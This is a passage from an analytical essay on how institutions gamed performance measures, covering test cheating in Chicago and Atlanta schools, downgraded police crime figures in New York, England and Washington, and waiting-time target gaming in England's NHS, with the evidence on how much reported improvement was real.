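Unusual answer patterns and temporary jumps in scores can each occur without cheating. Among classes with ordinary answer patterns, those with slightly odder answers were only slightly more likely to show a temporary jump. Among the few per cent of classes with the oddest answers, the likelihood rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the ordinary classes to the suspicious ones to estimate how many would show both signs by coincidence, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes on any one test, and in about 4 to 5 per cent of classes a year on at least one of the four tests they examined.

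The true rate of cheating is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered real data to imitate a teacher correcting six answers for half the class, their method detected fewer than 60 per cent of cases. It wrongly flagged an excellent teacher with similar gains only 2 per cent of the time.

In spring 2002 the district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average gains in reading since spring 2001, in points on the test's scale.

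| Classes | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest cheaters | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Random selection (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Average reading scores across the city rose by 14.3 points. The classes most likely to have cheated had reported gains twice as large, but their gains on the retest were slightly below the city average. The pupils in the second row did worse still, and their teachers had apparently covered up a bad year. Classes with large gains and normal answer patterns kept their full gains on the retest, so a large gain was not in itself a sign of fraud.

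Cheating responded to incentives. After the 1996 reforms it rose in low-scoring classes, where schools risked probation and pupils risked repeating a year, but not in average or better ones. In a class well below average, each of the two policies raised the chance of cheating by around half a percentage point, compared with a usual rate of 1.1 per cent on a given test. Yet the district did not dismiss the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years. Teachers who tested their own pupils, and so had more opportunity to cheat, were about 50 per cent more likely to do so.

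Even so, cheating accounted for at most 10 per cent of the rise in Chicago's scores between 1993 and 1999, according to an early version of the research that The Chicago Reporter covered.

### The Atlanta inquiry

Atlanta had much more cheating, and senior officials were involved. After Georgia's 2009 tests, a testing company scanned every elementary and middle school answer sheet in the state for erasures that changed a wrong answer to a right one. The state flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the average for its grade and subject. More than a fifth of classes were flagged at 52 of 90 schools in Atlanta, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of the state.

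The Governor's Special Investigators conducted more than 2,100 interviews and found cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined (*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, 2011). Of the 178 educators they implicated, 38 were principals and 82 confessed. Some teachers read answers aloud or pointed to them. Others met on weekends to change wrong answers on the answer sheets, and some made plastic templates to speed up the work. Because the investigators concentrated on schools with suspicious erasures, their figures can't be used to estimate how common cheating was in other American cities.

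In 2006 a new principal at Parks Middle School recruited teachers to change students' answers. One of them opened the sealed test booklets with a razor blade, copied them, and melted the plastic shut again with a lighter. The share of eighth-graders meeting the state standard in mathematics rose from 24 to 86 per cent in a year. In 2009 the state flagged 89.5 per cent of the school's classes, the highest share in Georgia. In 2010, after press coverage and after state monitors visited some of the district's schools, it flagged 4 per cent.

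The district's leaders had received clear warnings by early 2006. They publicly praised Parks and its principal, and reprimanded an educator who reported cheating. Like the Soviet officials in Harrison's files, they owed their reputations to the figures they were supposed to check. Governor Nathan Deal's office named pressure to meet targets as the main cause of the cheating in *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011). Thousands of children lost the extra teaching they were entitled to because their false scores were too high to qualify.

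### How much of the improvement was real

The best evidence that accountability raised real achievement also comes from NAEP. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, who also co-wrote the Chicago study, compared states that already had similar systems before 2002, where the federal law changed little, with states where it changed a great deal. If the law raised achievement, NAEP scores in the second group should have risen further above their earlier trend than scores in the first group did.

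By 2007, the estimated gain in fourth-grade mathematics scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) was about 0.23 standard deviations, close to the effect of small classes in Tennessee. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved, mainly among low-achieving pupils, but fourth-grade reading scores did not. The method assumes that without the No Child Left Behind Act, the two groups of states being compared would have kept to their earlier trends, which nobody can verify. But score inflation is an unlikely explanation for the gains, since schools had little reason to coach pupils for NAEP.

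The fraction of a reported gain that was real is harder to estimate. In Texas, reading gains on NAEP were between 30 and 50 per cent of those on TAAS. Counting only the improvement beyond the national trend cuts this to about a quarter for white pupils and nothing for others, though that may be too low because other states were adopting accountability in the same years. In the district Koretz and colleagues studied, apparently almost none of the mathematics gain was real. These are only two places, and Dee and Jacob did not compare the gains they found with results on the states' own tests. On this evidence, less than half of a steep rise on a high-stakes test is likely to appear on an independent one, and the fraction is likely to vary a great deal by subject and place.

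How pupils fare later in life provides another check, which schools cannot coach for. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas pupils who were in high school in the 1990s, under the same system that Klein and colleagues had criticised. The state rated each school largely on its pass rates, and the required rates rose over time. A school could therefore be at risk of a bad rating in one year but not in another, so the researchers could compare pupils from different years at the same school.

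When a school risked the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher on the state test. They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned about 1 per cent more at age 25. Schools that were safe from the lowest rating but had a chance of a better one produced no such benefit overall. Many of them classified more of their low-scoring pupils as needing special education, which removed those pupils' scores from the rating. Low-scoring pupils from these schools later completed less education and earned considerably less than similar pupils whose schools were not under that pressure.

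## Police crime figures in New York and England

Police forces compile the crime figures they are judged on from their own officers' reports, whereas American schools were judged on scores from tests that outsiders wrote. This gives the police more room to misreport. Misreporting is also harder to tell from honest error, because an officer has to judge what happened and how serious it was before the incident can be counted.

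### From complaint to crime figure

Vital City's *Why the actual state of crime might be worse than initially trumpeted* (2026) describes how New York police record crimes. The officer who answers a complaint decides whether a crime has occurred and files a report giving its type and severity. A supervisor signs the report, which enters the system within hours. In the next day or two, staff at the precinct (the local police station) may reclassify the crime, sometimes after calling the victim back. Detectives can request further changes as evidence comes in. Over the following weeks and months, auditors from outside the precinct check a sample of reports and send back those with mistakes.

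The simplest way to keep a crime out of the figures is to write no report, as some of the police in Campbell's clearance-rate example did. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in New York's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come to the station. Officers can also write up a crime as something milder. In *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014), retired officers describe a burglary written up as a trespass, a robbery as a theft plus a minor assault, and stolen goods as lost property or at a reduced value.

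Downgrading works because the headline figure covers only seven serious offences, which the New York police call index crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (the more serious kinds of theft) and car theft. A downgraded crime stays in the police records but drops out of the total that the public and senior officers watch.

Some crimes enter New York's monthly crime totals late for innocent reasons. A victim may die weeks after an attack, or medical records may show that an apparently minor assault broke a bone. Vital City compared the police department's first announcements with its later figures for 95 months between 2018 and 2025. Every monthly total had gone up, by 2.7 per cent on average. Vital City notes that officers and commanders have reasons to choose the lower category at first, while auditors look mainly for crimes classified too low. It does not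 attribute the increases to fraud.

New York's police department compares each new month's first count with the revised count for the same month a year earlier, which makes crime appear to fall. If 1,000 index crimes occurred in each month and the first count misses 26 of the new month's crimes, the department will announce a fall of 2.6 per cent. For April to June 2025 it announced a fall of 3.4 per cent, which later shrank to 0.5 per cent, according to Gothamist's *Crime is mostly down in NYC* (2026).

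### CompStat and the retired officers

In 1994 New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, introduced CompStat, short for "compare statistics". Staff mapped index crimes by computer, and at regular meetings the department's leaders questioned precinct commanders about their latest weekly figures. A commander with bad figures risked public humiliation and losing the post. Other forces copied the system, and in a 2011 survey 79 per cent of the 166 American police agencies that replied were using it.

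John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, an emeritus professor at John Jay College, suspected that this pressure was corrupting the figures. They sent their first questionnaire to 1,200 retired officers ranked captain or above, in cooperation with the union that represented most of the senior officers. When The New York Times covered the results in 2010, Eterno said that officers from the CompStat years had felt enormous pressure to downgrade index crimes. The police department disputed the findings and the method, as did the Manhattan Institute's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, which defended CompStat.

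Eterno and Silverman's second survey, with Arvind Verma, was larger and covered all ranks. In March 2012 they emailed 4,069 retired officers and received 1,962 replies, of which they used 1,770. They asked whether officers personally knew of any instance in which somebody had changed crime reports "to make crime numbers look better than they were". They also asked how much pressure precinct officers had felt from management, on a scale from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

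| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crime | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 |

These answers don't show how many reports officers altered. The percentages include any officer who knew of even one altered report in a whole career, and Eterno and colleagues concede that this knowledge could be second-hand. More than half of the retired officers did not reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. But everyone on the mailing list had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, so the sample may have been biased in the department's favour.

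Nearly a third of the officers who retired before CompStat also knew of altered reports, so CompStat did not create the practice. The large increase is among officers who retired after 2001, by which time reported crime had already fallen by more than 60 per cent. Eterno and colleagues suggest that CompStat worked well at first, and that commanders turned to "gaming numbers" once further reductions became difficult. The timing is uncertain, because officers who retired after 2001 were describing everything they had seen since 1994.

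### The 2013 review

In January 2011, after Schoolcraft's recordings had reached the press, Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to a Crime Reporting Review Committee. One died during the work, and the other two reported in 2013. They used the error rates that the department's own auditors had found to estimate what the citywide totals should have been. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) gives the results.

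| Offence | Published change, 2009 to 2010 | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

Every correction raised the department's crime figures, but none turned a fall into a rise. The committee estimated that the 2009 figures left out 619 felony assaults, compared with a published total of more than 16,000, and Morganteen (2013) reports that they also left out over 2,000 grand larcenies. The estimates were based on reports that officers had written, so they probably missed crimes for which nobody wrote a report.

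The committee called the auditing programme "robust" but found weaknesses in it, and cited proven misconduct in the 81st Precinct. It disagreed with Eterno and Silverman about the cause, because the officers and commanders it interviewed all denied that their superiors had pressed them to manipulate reports. Eterno replied that the interviewees came from only four precincts, which the department had chosen. Serving officers also had more to lose by admitting to such pressure than retired ones did.

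### Whether New York's crime really fell

By 2012 the department was publicising a fall of almost 80 per cent in index crime since 1990, but 58 per cent of the retired officers in the second survey said they were not confident that a fall of that size had happened. The criminologist Franklin Zimring looked for counts that the police did not control (Zimring, 2011, *How New York Beat Crime*). Health authorities keep their own record of every death, and his book *The City that Became Safe* gives a correlation of 0.999 between their homicide trend and the police trend over 19 years. For car theft, Zimring used data from two insurance industry bureaus. Police figures showed a fall of 94 per cent, and the more complete set of insurance claims showed one of slightly more than 90 per cent. A survey that asked New Yorkers about crimes they had suffered also showed marked falls in violent and property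 crime during the 1990s, according to Gotham Gazette (2004).

Most of the fall was therefore real, and the survey of retired officers is compatible with that. Suppose that police recorded all 100,000 index crimes in 1990, and that two decades later they recorded 20,000 while hiding a fifth of the true number. The true number would then be 25,000, and crime would have fallen by 75 per cent instead of 80. To invent the whole fall, police would have had to hide four crimes out of five. But if they began hiding a fifth of crimes in a single year, a year with no change would show a fall of 20 per cent. Commanders at CompStat meetings had to explain short-term changes, which a modest amount of downgrading can reverse.

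The insurance check is also consistent with some under-recording. The 94 per cent fall in the police figures leaves 6 car thefts for every original 100, while the fall of slightly over 90 per cent in the insurers' figures leaves about 9. The police may therefore have been missing about a third of the remaining car thefts, although changes in who buys insurance, or in how many claims are false, could also explain the gap.

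Murder and car theft are also the hardest index crimes to hide, because a murder leaves a body and a stolen car usually leads to an insurance claim. The evidence is weaker for assault and ordinary theft, where the 2013 committee found many of the errors. Emergency room visits for assault in New York rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Eterno and colleagues treat this as a warning sign. But better hospital records may explain part of the rise, because the same data include only 224 firearm assaults for all of 1999, which seems far too few for a city of eight million. Reports of lost property rose by 44 per cent between 1997 and 2004 (The Village Voice's *Something's Missing*), as one would expect if officers were recording some thefts as losses.

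### Unrecorded crime in England and Wales

Home Office rules require police in England and Wales to record a crime against a victim if it is more likely than not that one took place. *Crime recording* (2014), a report by HMIC, then the government's police inspectorate, quotes these rules. An officer who doubts a victim's account is supposed to record the crime first and investigate afterwards.

The household crime survey gave the first sign that police forces in England were not recording all the crimes reported to them. Its interviewers ask a large sample of people what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police, and no police force gains or loses from the answers. In the years before 2014, police figures for comparable offences had been falling faster than the survey's estimates. This could have meant that victims were reporting fewer crimes, or that the police were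 recording a smaller share of the crimes reported.

In 2013 James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police officer, said publicly that police massaged the crime figures. He called the practice "common knowledge at every level in every force", according to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*. He later resigned and said the force had driven him out. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime. By May its advisers on crime statistics were discussing the parliamentary report *Caught Red-Handed*, according to an agenda from the UK Statistics Authority (2015).

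The inspectorate then checked more than 8,000 reports that people had made to the police between November 2012 and October 2013. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* estimates that the police failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. They failed to record about a third of violent crimes and over a quarter of sexual offences, and the unrecorded crimes in the sample included 37 rapes (Professional Security's *Recording crime unacceptably bad*). Because the inspectors followed individual reports through the system, they could identify where crimes went unrecorded, which the household survey could not show.

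Not all of the 19 per cent should be treated as gaming. In one case, social services told a force that a father had bruised his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon, and the police recorded nothing, possibly because they misunderstood the rules. The inspectors rejected the claim that officers were under pressure to manipulate figures, according to Public Sector Executive. Yet when they surveyed over 17,000 police staff, 39 per cent of those who made recording decisions mentioned performance and other pressures. A national spokesman for the police chiefs listed "target culture" among the causes, along with workload, ignorance of the rules and poor supervision (NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014)).

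### The penalty for honest recording

A police force that starts recording crime properly will appear to have a surge in crime. Suppose victims report 10,000 crimes to each of two forces, and both record 81 per cent of them, the national average in the 2014 audit. The next year, victims report 5 per cent fewer crimes to each force, but only the first force improves its recording.

| Force | Crimes recorded in first year | Share recorded in second year | Crimes recorded in second year | Published change |
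|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves its recording | 8,100 | 95% | 9,025 | +11% |
| Carries on as before | 8,100 | 81% | 7,695 | −5% |

The force that records crime honestly looks much worse, even though it has done better on everything the public cares about. An AI company that reported its own incidents more fully than its rivals could also look worse than they do. A comment in The Crime Prevention Website's *HMIC publishes its report on crime recording* advised readers in 2014 to expect this kind of rise in recorded crime, while the household survey was still showing falls in most types of crime. Police-recorded violence did rise over the next few years without a matching rise in the survey, and later inspections found forces recording more than 90 per cent of the crimes that victims reported. Without the survey, it would have been hard to dispute that violence was rising.

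### The dispute over Washington's figures

In August 2025 President Donald Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., for a month to fight crime, though local officials said it was already falling. Four months later the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of manipulating the crime figures. Commanders had testified that Smith berated them for reporting increases and punished some with transfers and demotions (House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report*). Smith resigned, but denied telling anyone to change the numbers (Washington Examiner's *DC inspector general opens investigation into police's crime reporting system* (2026)). *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks*, a reply by the committee's Democratic staff, argues that crime had fallen significantly since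 2023.

As in New York, crime may have fallen even if police manipulated the figures. The Washington, D.C. police department's internal investigators found that officials had reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences, and several police leaders described a "culture of fear" under Smith (The Washington Times, 2026). Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges, but 13 senior officers faced possible dismissal. Homicides, which are hard to conceal, had fallen every year since 2023, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*.

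In July 2026, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General published *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, which examined the department's safeguards for crime data. The department had disbanded its independent review unit around 2013. Authorised users could reclassify an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it. The software logged every edit, but nobody routinely read the logs. Some staff told the inspectors that supervisors had steered classifications towards the trend they wanted.

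The inspectors did not test whether the published figures were accurate. The Associated Press noted that the inspectors had not indicated any fraud or intent (Fields, 2026, *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*). The headline of Crozier (2026), *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the Left pinned against Trump*, goes well beyond their findings.

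The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, except that it declined to compare emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. It argued that operators are not trained in criminal law and have only a brief phone call to go on, so their categories will often differ from an officer's. The inspector general answered that the comparison could also reveal calls that had never led to a crime report. In August 2025 a police supervisor had told a dispatcher to log three calls about separate burglaries as a single event, and the mistake was discovered because the dispatcher questioned the instruction.

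## Hospital waiting-time targets in England

The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and provides most health care in the United Kingdom free of charge, but patients often have to wait. In the early 1990s some people waited more than two years for an operation, and Tony Blair's Labour Party won the 1997 election on pledges that included shorter waits. From 2000 the government in England set strict waiting-time targets and punished managers who missed them. The other three UK countries did not, so researchers can compare similar health services with and without the punishments.

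### Fifty measures and three stars

The government introduced star ratings for hospitals in 2001 and added ambulance services in 2002. From 2003 to 2005, it rated every type of NHS organisation in England, about 600 organisations in all. Each rating reduced about 50 measures to a single published score of zero to three stars. A few "key targets", mostly for waiting times, counted much more than the rest.

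In the last year of the ratings, an ambulance service that narrowly missed a key target received two penalty points, and one that missed it badly received six, which meant zero stars. A service that reached 64 per cent of its most urgent calls in time therefore got no stars, however good its other work was, while one that reached 65 per cent could still get some.

Managers of three-star organisations gained more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe the consequences for hospitals with no stars. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, which had a circulation of over three million, attacked the heads of nine zero-star hospitals across two pages. Nurses at one such hospital asked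 for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform.

Bevan and Hamblin argue that public shame can change an institution's behaviour even if it loses no customers. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which the health researcher Judith Hibbard and colleagues published a ranking of some hospitals, gave others their results privately, and gave a third group nothing. The publicly ranked hospitals made significantly more effort to improve, although patients did not move from low-ranked hospitals to high-ranked ones.

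The star ratings were a poor guide to the quality of treatment. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood's NHS examples of their four types of provider show how much the ratings could miss. The "saint" is St George's, a London hospital that reported two runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme itself in 2000. The "honest trier" is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which in the 1990s did not conceal the very high death rate among children who had heart surgery there. The "reactive gamers" are family doctors' practices that, given a target to see patients within 48 hours, refused to book appointments further ahead. The "rational maniac" is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients.

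None of the failures at St George's, at Bristol or in Shipman's practice would have cost the organisation a star.

### The reported gains

The reported share of patients who stayed longer than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming in. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening (category A) within eight minutes. The table shows how many services reached that level for category A calls and for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target.

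| Calls reached within eight minutes | Services reaching 75% in 2000–01 | Services reaching 75% in 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| Less urgent | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

The share of less urgent calls that the slowest service reached within eight minutes fell from 35 to 27 per cent. The government wanted some of this shift, since it had told ambulance services to put the most urgent calls first. But the fall also shows that the improvement was limited to calls that counted towards the target.

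At the end of March 2003, hospitals in England reported that virtually nobody had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland 10 per cent of people on the list had waited that long, in Wales 16 per cent and in Northern Ireland 22 per cent. Ambulance response times followed the same pattern. Wales had the same eight-minute target as England, to be met by the end of 2001. When its ambulance service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. The Welsh service spent more per head than rural services in England, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the failures.

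### Ambulance times just under eight minutes

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, which regulated the quality of NHS care, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of over eight minutes to under eight. The Commission then examined the times at every service in England. Normally the number of calls declines gradually as response times get longer, but at some services it rose to a spike at eight minutes and then dropped abruptly.

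To test whether a drop was too large to be chance, the Commission fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. Suppose the trend predicts 500 calls in that minute and the service has recorded 300. About 200 calls are missing, and staff have probably changed the times of many of them to 8 minutes or less. The Commission found signs of such corrections at about a third of services. One service had a spike at every whole minute, but this was not gaming, because staff there rounded the times they entered by hand.

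The Commission estimated that corrections improved a service's result by at most 6 per cent, while results had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the target made ambulances substantially faster.

That estimate covers only altered times, but services could also game the definition of an urgent call. Some put fewer than 10 per cent of their emergency calls in category A and others more than 50 per cent, so two services that both reported 75 per cent might have been counting very different patients. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could get there in time, or changed the category afterwards. The Commission found hard evidence of this at only one service, but the practice is difficult to prove from the records because changing a category leaves no spike in the response times. There were also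 strong allegations that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.

The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that 6 of 31 ambulance services had recorded response times inaccurately. In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The Commission had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service had changed its leadership at least twice since.

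### What hospitals did

Hospitals had more ways to game their targets, and the practices came to light through several different routes.

| Practice | Effect on the figures | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping patients in ambulances outside the emergency department | Delayed the start of the four-hour clock | Commission inspections |
| Putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds | Ended the wait for a bed, which had a 12-hour limit | A Commission inspection |
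| Bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring waits | Improved results for that period only | Surveys of doctors by their trade union |
| Cancelling and delaying follow-up eye appointments | Made room for new patients, whose waits counted | The hospital's own incident reports, cited by a parliamentary committee |
| Wrongly adjusting waiting lists | Shortened recorded waits | An investigation by the National Audit Office |

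The clearest harm was to eye patients. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients partly by postponing appointments for patients it was already treating, and 25 of those patients lost their sight over two years. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only cases for which staff filled in an incident form. An audit of the waiting times would not have found this output distortion, since the reported waits for new patients may have been accurate.

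Holding patients in ambulances improved a hospital's result by moving the delay into the ambulance service's figures. It also kept ambulances outside the hospital when they were needed elsewhere. The ratings assessed hospitals and ambulance services separately, so a hospital was not penalised for slowing the ambulance service.

The National Audit Office found that nine NHS organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had done so for about three years or more. Some cases involved junior staff following an incorrect procedure, and others appeared deliberate. Four organisations identified the problem themselves, but the other five cases emerged only after outside pressure.

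In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported waits that short. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or count from a different moment, so the 19-point gap does not show how many records were false. Such errors should stay roughly constant over time, which makes the trend more informative. The share of surveyed patients who reported waiting less than four hours rose by 8 points from 69 per cent in 2002–03, while the official share rose by about 19 points from 77 per cent in 2002. On this rough comparison, the improvement reported by patients was about two fifths of the official one.

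### The missing audit

Much of the data came from the organisations that the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically. Central officials checked whether the figures were complete and consistent, but evidence of gaming turned up mostly by accident. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole". They suggest that a suspicious reader might think it was deliberate, because the government had promised shorter waits and had little reason to look for evidence against its own success. Soviet supervisors also had little reason to look for gaming, because they depended on the same figures as the factories below them.

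Officials may also have believed that the nearly 20 bodies already inspecting or regulating parts of the health service provided enough oversight. But Bevan and Hamblin point out that witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 2002 about the problems with ambulance data, and the government still did little about them. When it later replaced the ratings, it gave responsibility for checking data to a regulator with no staff based in NHS organisations.

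In the best-known estimate of how common gaming was, Bevan and Hood wrote that a "significant minority" of organisations gamed their targets, "ranging from 7 to 33 per cent" in the studies they reviewed. The lower figure apparently comes from spot checks by the Audit Commission, a public auditor, which found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 hospital organisations. The upper figure matches the third of ambulance services with corrected times.

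Each percentage counts the organisations that one investigation caught gaming in one particular way. The percentages don't show what share of all organisations gamed something, because a hospital that reported its waiting lists honestly might still have kept patients in ambulances. They also don't show how much of the improvement was false, since an ambulance service that altered a few calls counts the same as one that altered hundreds. The Audit Commission found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of the 41 organisations it checked, and somebody had to judge which of those errors were deliberate.

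To counter gaming of ambulance response times, Bevan and Hamblin proposed also measuring the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If response times improve but this share does not, somebody should investigate how the service achieved its times.

### The case that the targets worked

The economist Carol Propper and colleagues made the most careful comparison with the rest of the UK. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had kept similar policies until the UK government handed over control of health in 1999. They estimated the effect of the English regime as

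effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

If the share of patients waiting over six months fell by 4 percentage points in England and rose by 2 in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 points. Subtracting the Scottish change removes anything that affected both countries equally.

The method depends on comparable data, and Scotland's published figures were misleading. Scottish hospitals gave some patients a code that excluded them from the published waiting list, for example because they had turned down a date or had a low-priority condition. In December 2002, 28 per cent of the people waiting had such a code. The published figures show almost nobody waiting over 12 months at any time between 1997 and 2004, but the share averages nearly 12 per cent when these patients are included. (The 10 per cent that Bevan and Hood give for March 2003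 presumably includes at least some of them.) Scottish managers had much less to fear from a bad figure, so misleading figures can arise even without harsh punishments.

Propper and colleagues therefore compared England with Scotland in three ways: with the coded patients, without them, and using hospital discharge records. All three showed a large effect. The share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. By the more cautious estimates, the English regime cut waits of over six months by about a fifth and waits of over a year by about 60 per cent.

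The discharge records also provide a check on England's official list. They count a patient's whole wait from the decision to admit, including any time the hospital suspended the patient from the list. By March 2003 the official share of patients in England waiting over a year had fallen to about zero, but in the discharge records it never fell below 2.4 per cent during the period studied, which ended a year later. Hospitals had made these waits much rarer but had not quite eliminated them.

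A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for the harm that critics had predicted. Average waits for planned treatment in England had fallen by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the longest waits by much more. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland and emergency admissions did not fall, so English hospitals had not shortened waits by treating fewer people. The researchers did not find that urgent patients had lost their places to people who had waited longer. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, both for all patients and for those with heart attacks.

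Propper and colleagues found that hospitals manipulated their lists. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would wait longer than the target allowed unless it treated them in the next three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed about 14 more from the list and suspended about 8 more. About a third of the extra departures from the active list therefore involved no treatment, although some of the removals and suspensions were probably justified.

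*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) similarly compared England and Wales, and an earlier version also found that the targets had shortened waits.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, defended the four-hour emergency target. They used data from all 155 hospital organisations in England to look for neglect of unmeasured work and for improvements that existed only on paper. They found that waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had suggested.

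Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied emergency visits in 2011–13, when hospitals had to deal with 95 per cent of patients within four hours. Hospitals that missed the target could be fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. The researchers had no comparison group because every hospital faced the same target. However, a very large number of patients left the emergency department right at four hours, so the researchers used waits further from that limit to estimate what the distribution of waiting times would have looked like without the target.

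Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) concluded that the target shortened the waits of the patients it affected by 21 minutes. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the figure at 19 minutes, or 8 per cent. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to the hospital's wards. Many of these admissions seem to have been placeholders, since the patients received hardly any further treatment, but they still increased what the government paid for hospital stays by about 5 per cent.

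Among the affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent. The reduction was largest for the groups whose waits had shortened most, and did not depend on how many extra patients the hospital admitted. The researchers think the shorter waits saved lives, not the extra admissions, but in a summary on VoxEU they call this evidence suggestive rather than causal. The estimate of lives saved also assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were otherwise similar to the rest. The two groups matched on the characteristics the researchers could observe, but doctors may have noticed unrecorded differences.

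If the estimate is right, a spike at a target is poor evidence of gaming on its own. Ambulance staff produced one by changing the recorded times and emergency doctors did so largely by seeing patients sooner, but an outsider could not have told the two apart from the distributions alone.

### What remains in dispute

Most researchers accept that waits in England fell because of the target regime, but they disagree about how much patients benefited. Kelman and Friedman found no side effects in emergency departments, while Bevan and Hood described several, and Gruber and colleagues later found that doctors admitted patients to meet the target. These findings may be compatible, because a statistical study of all hospitals can miss a practice that only a few adopt, and Gruber and colleagues studied a later period, when hospitals faced heavy fines. Nobody has fully explained why so many patients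 reported longer waits than the hospitals did.

Death rates also do not measure non-fatal harm, such as 25 people going blind. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated. Someone whom a hospital had wrongly removed from its waiting list might never appear in the data.

England introduced tougher targets, publication of results and threats to managers' jobs at the same time, so the comparison with Scotland cannot show which of them worked. Spending was also rising. When Propper and colleagues allowed for the number of NHS staff, the estimated effect on waits of over six months shrank by about two fifths but remained clear. Later events in Scotland suggest that accountability mattered. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* (2014), Scotland eventually matched England's performance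 by holding its health service more strictly to its targets. LSE was describing research by one of its own professors, Gwyn Bevan, who had helped to develop the star ratings while working at the Commission.

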